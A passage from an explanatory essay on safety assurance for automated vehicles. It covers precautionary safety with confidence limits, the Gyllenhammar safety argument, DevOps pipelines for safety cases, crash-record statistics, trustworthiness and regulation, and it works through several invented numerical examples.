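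*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* makes the same comparison using average times between events. One animal per 10,000 hours and at most one severe injury per 10 million hours again give a ratio of 10^-3. The car can slow down, or the manufacturer can improve it until it is safe enough at the higher speed.

The second step is the hardest. It needs simulations of what happens at each speed, and the subset simulation method from the previous section could reduce their number. Gyllenhammar and colleagues guided that method with a measure that combines the Brake Threat Number with collision speed, so one set of runs gave the probabilities of several injury levels. They tested it on a deliberately weakened adaptive cruise control in scenarios where other cars cut in ahead.

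### What the 2022 and 2026 papers add

How often adverse events occur (the exposure) and how often the perception system fails can only be estimated. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, including Törngren, 2022) accounts for this with statistical confidence limits. It models both rates and calculates the highest speed at which the safety claim still holds. As the fleet collects more data, the limits tighten and the permitted speed can rise.

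The invented animal example shows how this works. Suppose the true rate is 10^-4 per hour, and the car has to use the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate:

| Data so far | Upper limit on animals per hour | Highest allowed chance of severe injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 animal in 10,000 hours | 4.7 × 10^-4 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 10 animals in 100,000 hours | 1.7 × 10^-4 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100 animals in 1 million hours | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1 in 1,200 |

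All three rows have the same average, but with the least data the car must be almost five times as cautious as the true rate requires. A manufacturer can therefore start with slow vehicles and let them speed up as evidence accumulates, without first driving hundreds of millions of hours.

*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026), which Törngren also co-authored, generalises the method. The framework can handle limits on accidents, injuries and deaths together, and it accounts for what other road users might do to avoid a collision. In the simulated case study, a pedestrian steps into the road while another vehicle follows behind the car. Braking hard protects the pedestrian but may cause a rear-end collision. As the poster also shows, a car with nobody behind it can brake harder and therefore drive faster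 within the same norm, so a close follower limits a car's speed much as weak brakes would.

The case study found safety benefits from using several injury levels. This makes sense, because a limit on collisions alone would not distinguish a bump at walking pace from a crash at 50 km/h.

The published examples so far cover only a few kinds of events, and nobody has shown that the method scales to everything that can happen on a road. Exposure also depends on how the car drives. A car that often passes close to parked vehicles will meet more people stepping out from between them, so data from one software version may not apply to the next.

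### From acceptable safety down to the sensors

The 2025 *Safety Argument Fragment* by Gyllenhammar and colleagues combines these pieces in one structure. It builds on Wardziński's 2008 proposal that a vehicle should adapt its driving to its awareness of the situation. The central component is the *situation awareness model*, the vehicle's running estimate of its surroundings and its own capabilities, with their uncertainties. Precautionary safety adds limits on how the car may drive. The planner can use these limits to accept or reject proposed paths, much as a supervisor would, or to calculate a path that respects them from the start. The second option could give better driving but takes more computation.

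The argument has 20 goals, G1 to G20, each of which rests on the goals below it. The table groups them and adds the research gaps that the authors list:

| Goals | What has to be true | Gaps the authors name |
|---|---|---|
| G1–G3 | The system is acceptably safe because it meets the norm, and the norm includes every loss event | None listed |
| G4, G10–G14 | The situation awareness model is reliable, as are the sensors, perception outputs, reported vehicle capabilities and anomaly detection beneath it | Reliable estimates of sensor, perception and vehicle capabilities; a dependable model; how to deploy anomaly detection |
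| G5, G15–G17 | Driving within the limits of precautionary safety meets the norm | Extending the method to all loss events and to a full driving system |
| G6 | The situation awareness model includes these limits correctly | How to include them |
| G7 | The car drives accordingly | An approximate model that is fast enough to use on the road |
| G8, G18–G20 | The models fit the operational design domain, and fleet data keep them up to date | Safety effects of continuous data collection |
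| G9 | The car stays within its operational design domain | None listed |

In the example of the pedestrian at dusk, the argument starts with the claim that the car is acceptably safe. That claim depends on severe injuries to pedestrians staying within the norm, which depends on the car driving slowly enough given its chance of missing someone. This in turn depends on the network and its sensors reporting that chance correctly.

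The paper deliberately leaves the concrete evidence for each goal to future work, so the argument fragment is a plan for a safety case and does not show that any particular vehicle is safe. Its main advantage is that engineers can use it to determine what they need from a neural network. The network may make mistakes, provided the rest of the system receives a correct estimate of how often it does.

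### Are the stated uncertainties reliable?

The method works only if the stated uncertainties are statistically reliable, which is hard to achieve. When the system puts the chance of missing an animal at 0.5%, for example, it should miss about one in 200. But the 0.5% may come from the same network that misses the animal, or from another learned component.

To continue the invented example, suppose the car has slowed down as required. At the new speed, the chance of a severe injury is 10% if the network misses the animal and 0.05% if it detects it. With a miss rate of 0.5%, the total is

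0.005 × 0.1 + 0.995 × 0.0005 ≈ 10^-3,

which just meets the norm. If the true miss rate is 5%, the total is about 5.5 × 10^-3. The car then exceeds the norm more than fivefold while its own calculation shows that everything is in order.

The network's stated uncertainty also has to be correct in each driving condition, not only on average. At one fixed speed, an average miss rate of 0.5% would keep the fleet within the norm even if most of the misses happened at dusk. But precautionary safety lets the car drive faster when the stated uncertainty is low. If the network is overconfident at dusk, the car will drive too fast when the network misses the most.

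A miss rate of 0.5% is still much easier to check than a frequency of 10^-7 per hour, because about 600 independent encounters without a miss would establish it with 95% confidence. This seems to be the best argument for the approach, since it replaces an impossible test with a large one. The number of encounters grows with the number of conditions, and the 1,024 combinations from the previous section would need about 614,000. If a vehicle meets one animal every 10,000 hours, even the first 600 encounters would take 6 million hours of normal driving, so engineers would have to stage or simulate most of them.

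Gyllenhammar and colleagues acknowledge that how to build a perception system with such reliable estimates, when it may depend on machine learning, "remains an open research question". They also suggest that the situation awareness model reduces the need for detailed safety cases for learned components, because it confines their effects, but add that such cases are still necessary. The need for them deserves more weight than the reduction, because an overconfident estimate passes straight through the model and into the choice of speed.

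Anomaly detection is one of three partial answers in the work of Törngren and his colleagues. It can warn of unfamiliar inputs, but how well it does so depends on the detector, and they list its deployment as a gap.

A limited operational design domain probably helps more. If the car drives only on dry motorways in daylight, engineers have far fewer conditions to test, and the people and animals they worry about are rarer, but the car is less useful. The car must also detect when it is about to leave its domain, and the authors accept that it will sometimes detect this too late. A description such as "dry motorway in daylight" also doesn't determine which images the camera will produce, because the sun may be low or the lens dirty.

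The third answer is to accept worse performance at first, which the companion to the 2025 review suggests could allow precautionary safety to overcome the problem of learned components. Confidence limits protect against having too little data, as the table of animal sightings shows, but not against data from the wrong conditions. A million hours of summer driving would give a narrow range for the miss rate in summer but very little information about the miss rate in snow.

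Engineers could avoid the problem by assuming that the network misses every animal. In the example, the car would have to drive slowly enough that a collision without braking had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a severe injury. That speed might be very low, which hardly anyone would want from an automated car. Driving any faster requires some trust in the network's estimates.

Recent work gives reasons to be careful with that trust. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) points out that most approaches to safe learned driving assume accurate observations, although real cameras have dirty or wet lenses and perception is uncertain. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examines end-to-end systems, which use learned components to go directly from sensor data to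 driving decisions. It says their safety degrades unpredictably in bad weather, when images are distorted or after sensors fail. This doesn't directly show whether stated uncertainties are correct, but unpredictable degradation is a serious problem for a method that has to predict the chance of harm at each speed. An end-to-end system may not even have a separate perception output with an uncertainty attached, and without one there would be nothing from which to build the situation awareness model in the 2025 argument.

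## What must change in engineering practice, and where do trustworthiness and explainability come in?

A manufacturer's uncertainty estimates may be correct at release but become wrong later, as electric scooters appear, the council rebuilds a junction, or the manufacturer changes the software. In *Industrial Edge-based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Törngren, Thompson and colleagues (2021) describe a tradition in safety-critical industries in which companies develop, verify and certify a system, then change it as little as possible. That suits a lift in an office building, whose surroundings hardly change. Törngren and colleagues expect future cyber-physical systems to need upgrades as people discover new risks, and they write that it is not clear how to do this at a reasonable cost.

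### A safety case for every release

Software companies already release updates continually through *DevOps*, which joins development and operations in one loop. Developers use data from the running system to guide the next version, and automated tests check it before release. If an update breaks an online shop, the company can restore the old version within minutes, but a faulty update to a car may injure someone before anybody notices.

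In *DevOps Safety* (2024), Cassel, Beckman and colleagues argue that automated vehicles need this loop but that current methods do not support it. Törngren is one of the twelve authors, most of whom work in industry. In their view, ordinary DevOps puts too little emphasis on assurance, and much of the safety analysis is still manual and must cover the whole vehicle in its environment. Adding the traditional safety process to each update would take at least many months and could take years.

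They want to build the safety case in the same automated pipeline as the software. Törngren has a diagram of this in his May 2026 slides: releases N and N+1 each have their own safety case, and both draw on a common architecture and information model. The information model is a structured record that links each requirement to the components that fulfil it and to the evidence. For a pedestrian detector, the loop might run like this:

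1. Version N drives only in daylight. The engineers want version N+1 to drive at dusk as well, so they decide in advance which data they will need.
2. While people drive the cars at dusk, the new network runs in *shadow mode*: it processes the camera images but does not control anything.
3. The engineers compare its detections with those of other sensors and retrain it where it misses people.
4. Software traces which claims in the safety case depend on the changed parts, and the engineers repeat the tests for those claims.
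5. The pipeline assembles the safety case for version N+1, and people review it before the release.

The planning in step 1 matters because engineers cannot use data that nobody recorded. In his slides, Törngren describes forward-looking data gathering as key and lists access, quality and the business model as issues. The business model is an obstacle because the company that needs the data may not be the one that operates the vehicles.

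The research project TADDO2 is trying to develop such a process. It follows a preliminary study that Törngren led from June 2023 to March 2024, according to KTH's *TADDO*. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, is providing SEK 15.2 million until May 2027, according to its *Trustworthy Automated Driving DevOps TADDO2* (2024). Törngren leads the work at KTH, and the partners listed in KTH's *TADDO2* include the truck maker Scania and the freight company Einride. According to SAFER, a Swedish traffic-safety centre, the project is meant to allow functionality to grow in many frequent steps, each with a complete safety case before deployment.

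Small steps make the effects of each change easier to trace, but many of them can still add up to a very different car. TADDO2 partly funded the 2025 safety argument fragment, but *DevOps Safety* sets out research directions and does not report a trial of the whole pipeline.

A newer project, VerSACE (2026–2028), works on linking field data to safety claims. Suppose a safety case assumes that visibility within the operational design domain is at least 100 metres. The fleet can confirm or falsify this only if the cars record visibility in the same terms. KTH's *VerSACE* explains that such a link would also let a manufacturer collect only the evidence a release requires. SAFER says the project will try to falsify assumptions and will plan tools that automate part of the upkeep of a safety case.

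### Is the bottleneck real?

*The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Chalmers, the University of Gothenburg and Volvo Cars, supports the diagnosis. It sorts the problems it found in the literature on DevOps for automated driving into 11 groups. One source it cites estimates that updating the safety case for a single bug fix can take up to two weeks, and a new feature or a larger operational design domain would take longer. By contrast, the robotaxi company AutoX reported updating its software within two days. The figures come from different companies and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that updating the safety case can easily take longer than updating the software.

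The proposed solutions have weaker support. Nouri and colleagues found no publication that questioned any of them, but agreement among proposals is not much evidence that a method will work on a full vehicle. Nouri and colleagues call for more research into how well the solutions work.

The review describes experiments in which GPT-4 drafted hazard analyses and safety cases, and people checked the results. Today's models are far more capable, so drafting these documents and tracing changes may soon take much less time. Engineers will still have to review the output, and even a well-written safety case does not help without measurements of the network's performance, such as how often it misses people at dusk.

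Törngren acknowledges a deeper problem on the same slide, the "residual risk ('completeness') challenge". A pipeline can check that every claim has evidence, but it cannot check that the claims cover everything that might go wrong. Operational data help only if a person or a system detects the event. For example, a car that saves its data only when its camera and radar disagree would record nothing if both missed a pedestrian who stepped back just in time.

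Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with crash statistics and data on how often dangerous events occur, which engineers can collect independently of any particular driving system. They accept that some rare events have not happened yet, but expect a good bound on how likely these are. This seems reasonable for animals that run into the road, which human drivers also encounter, but it is less convincing for failures peculiar to automation. Nouri and colleagues describe an accident in which a Cruise robotaxi severely injured a pedestrian, after which California suspended the company's permits. The car's perception had detected the pedestrian and the vehicle next to it, and the investigation found no hardware or software failure. One problem was that the car had an inaccurate model of its surroundings after the crash, which is hard to foresee from statistics about human drivers.

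### Can engineers update one module at a time?

Continuous assurance would take much less work if engineers could leave most of the safety case unchanged. Gyllenhammar and colleagues claim that their 2025 argument allows this. As long as the interfaces around the situation awareness model remain valid, engineers can update the models that support it without necessarily redoing the safety work for other modules. Their example is a new exposure model, which estimates how often events occur, such as animals entering the road. The safety argument for perception remains valid because the perception system does not use the exposure model.

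Even in this example, the engineers may have to extend the argument for perception. If the new model shows that animals are rarer than expected, precautionary safety may allow the car to drive faster. The camera then has less time to detect each obstacle and may produce more blurred images. The existing argument still holds only if it already covered the higher speed.

A retrained perception network is a harder case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera network and the radar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. After retraining, the camera network misses only 0.5%, but the radar also misses half of those people, so both sensors now miss one pedestrian in 400. The combined system misses 25 times as many pedestrians as before, even though the network itself misses half as many. The interface looks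 the same because the network still outputs positions and confidence values in the same format.

The timing of errors can cause similar trouble. If the tracking software can bridge a gap of 0.2 seconds, it will cope with a network that often misses a pedestrian in a single image. A new network might miss pedestrians in fewer images but lose one person for a whole second, which is longer than the software can bridge.

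The claim can therefore hold for a learned component only if a "valid" interface includes the component's pattern of errors. Gyllenhammar and colleagues require the modularity to hold throughout development and testing, and suggest framing some goals as contracts. A suitable contract might limit how often the camera and radar miss the same person in each driving condition, and how long a miss may last.

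Checking such a contract takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that both sensors miss the same person less than once in 5,000 encounters, engineers need about 15,000 independent encounters in each condition, with no joint miss. They can replay recorded sensor data through every new network, which is much cheaper than driving again. But if they keep adjusting the network until it passes the same recordings, the recordings gradually stop being an independent test.

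Modular updating looks most useful for exposure models and for parts with simple physical limits, such as brakes. It saves less work for perception, which manufacturers are likely to retrain often. But if the contract has enough margin, engineers might not have to re-examine the planner after each retraining.

### What can a driverless fleet's crash record show?

Crash records are a more direct check, since driverless cars already carry passengers. Researchers compare a fleet's crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives 15 recommendations for such studies, grouped under quality and validity, transparency, and interpretation. Several of its authors worked at Waymo or Cruise, whose fleets such studies evaluate, while others came from universities and insurance organisations.

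A national average crash rate that includes driving in snow and on motorways is an unfair baseline for a robotaxi that avoids both. Human drivers also leave many minor collisions unreported, whereas a robotaxi can record them all.

Even a perfect comparison would provide much more evidence about common crashes than about deaths. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that human drivers have one injury crash per million kilometres and one fatal crash per 100 million, and that a driverless fleet has half the rate of each.

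| Fleet record | Crashes expected with human drivers | Crashes expected with the fleet | What a typical result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes in 100 million km | 100 | 50 | The fleet is clearly safer (95% interval for 50 crashes: 37 to 66) |
| Injury crashes in 10 million km | 10 | 5 | The fleet may be no safer (95% interval for 5 crashes: 1.6 to 11.7) |
| Fatal crashes in 100 million km | 1 | 0.5 | Very little, since even a fleet as dangerous as human drivers has a 37% chance of none |

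The calculation used for road tests implies that the fleet would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show that its rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of human drivers. A good record on injury crashes makes a low death rate more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because a car might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions in traffic and still fail to detect someone lying on a dark road.

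Frequent releases make this worse. If the 100 million kilometres cover ten software versions equally, each version has only the 10 million in the middle row, which is not enough even for injury crashes. Engineers can combine data from different versions only if they have other reason to believe the newest one is no worse. Crash counts are therefore mainly a late check on a new release, and the safety case for approving it has to rely on evidence that accumulates faster, such as near misses and the safety performance indicators in UL 4600.

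### Trustworthiness is broader than safety

A car that never leaves the garage can be safe, but it is useless. Törngren and his co-authors use *trustworthiness* for a wider set of properties than safety. They explain in their edge-computing paper that the word used to concern security and how people come to trust machines, but now also covers dependability (reliability, availability, maintainability, safety and security), transparency, explainability and fairness.

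The paper examines manufacturing, road transport, energy and defence, drawing largely on discussions among the industrial partners of TECoSA, Törngren's research centre. It sorts the needs of these applications into eight categories. Four of them (safety, availability, security and transparency) come under dependability and trustworthiness. The other four are awareness of surroundings and people, algorithms, the ability to work with other systems and adapt, and real-time behaviour. The categories are based on the judgement of experienced engineers, not on a measurement of how often each need arises.

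Real-time behaviour includes predictability and depends on the age of data as well as on deadlines. For example, a roadside computer might warn a car about a cyclist hidden behind a van. If the cyclist rides at 20 km/h and the message is half a second old, the reported position is almost 3 metres off. Such a computer could prevent a crash or cause one, so Törngren and colleagues require evidence that new edge-based solutions do not increase risk.

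Many of these properties conflict. Stopping whenever the network is unsure reduces the risk of hitting someone but makes the service less available. A security hole needs an update tomorrow, but the safety case may take two weeks. Fleet data help engineers find failures but can also reveal where people travel. Some factories hesitate to share their operating data because they can reveal production volumes and, indirectly, profits. The paper calls for methods that deal with these properties together but doesn't explain how to weigh one against another.

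### Who needs an explanation?

Törngren and colleagues treat explainability as part of transparency and connect it to verification and failures. They write that in both cases people need monitoring and ways to understand why a system behaves as it does. They also include reporting and forensics in managing failures.

They do not say which explanation each person should receive, but the needs differ. A developer who learns that the network missed a cyclist wants to know which feature of the image caused the error. An assessor needs to see why the evidence supports a claim, which may not require explaining any single decision. An operator who has to take over needs a much shorter explanation, such as "camera blocked, stopping on the right". After a crash, an investigator needs a record of what the car detected, what it predicted and why it chose its path.

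The paper also describes factory robots that turn sensor data into a structured representation of their surroundings, including the people nearby. A person can inspect such a representation more easily than a network's weights. Ahmad Terra co-authored one of the studies the paper cites for this. Terra is listed as a former doctoral student on Törngren's KTH profile and received his doctorate in February 2026.

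Separately, Salay and Czarnecki found that inspectors cannot read a neural network as they would read code. Explaining a decision does not solve this problem. Nouri and colleagues mention Grad-CAM, a technique that produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a network's classification. If the map for a detected pedestrian highlights the pavement instead of the person, the developer has found a likely weakness. But a sensible heat map does not show how often the network will miss people at dusk.

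Conversely, engineers could measure that miss rate reliably without being able to explain any individual miss. A reliable miss rate is more important than explanations for the safety argument in the previous section. Explanations are most useful for finding out what to fix and for learning from an accident.

### Drivers, engineers and regulators

In his HiPEAC article, Törngren also stresses the *automation paradox*, which is that the more a machine does by itself, the harder the situations it leaves to people when it fails. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which his slides cite. A car that needs help every ten minutes keeps its driver alert, but if it needs help only once a year, the driver will probably be reading when it happens, will be out of practice, and will face a situation the automation could not handle.

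His example is the Boeing 737 accidents linked to MCAS, a flight-control system. Nouri and colleagues appear to discuss the same case but draw a different lesson, that the manufacturer put speed and competitiveness before a thorough safety process when it modified an existing aircraft. Both lessons apply to cars that receive frequent updates.

The slides list over-trust and under-trust as further pitfalls. A driver who over-trusts the car stops watching the road, and one who under-trusts it may switch off a function that would have prevented a crash. Drivers learn from experience what a car can do, and an update can change that. If version N always stopped for cyclists at a particular junction and version N+1 sometimes doesn't, the driver's trust is still based on version N. A safety case for a car that relies on its driver should therefore cover what the driver expects after an update, as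 well as what the software does.

Engineers need new skills too. Törngren calls for renewed education, lifelong learning and networks in which companies and universities share knowledge. In his slides, he also calls for reskilling and clear responsibilities within organisations. Nouri and colleagues say one practical cause of delay is that safety experts often work apart from the developers, so problems surface late. They describe a proposal to put a person with safety knowledge in each development team while keeping the final assessor independent. That seems easier to achieve than the fully automated pipeline, and companies could begin now.

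Törngren wants regulation to take a middle course between conservatism and unregulated deployment, which he calls the "Wild west". On one slide, he proposes "controlled and informed testing and deployment" as the sweet spot and marks Europe's current position only with a question mark. In 2021 he had compared the investment in AI and automated vehicles to a gold rush and warned that it could bring unnecessarily complex systems to market. He wanted societies to introduce new systems in a controlled way, "balancing innovation with some caution".

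Törngren's main practical suggestions are test beds and *regulatory sandboxes*, in which an authority allows a limited trial under its supervision. They fit the technical argument well, because a small fleet on a few streets exposes few people to danger and produces the first operational data, which the maker needs to justify a larger deployment.

The difficult decision is when to expand the trial. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year cover 5 million kilometres, too few to estimate the rate of deaths and hardly enough for injuries. The regulator would need other evidence, such as whether the cars' predictions of near misses and missed detections matched what happened. Törngren's slides do not propose a threshold for expansion. Unless one is agreed in advance, a company under commercial pressure can always argue that the results are good enough, while a cautious regulator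 may keep asking for another year.
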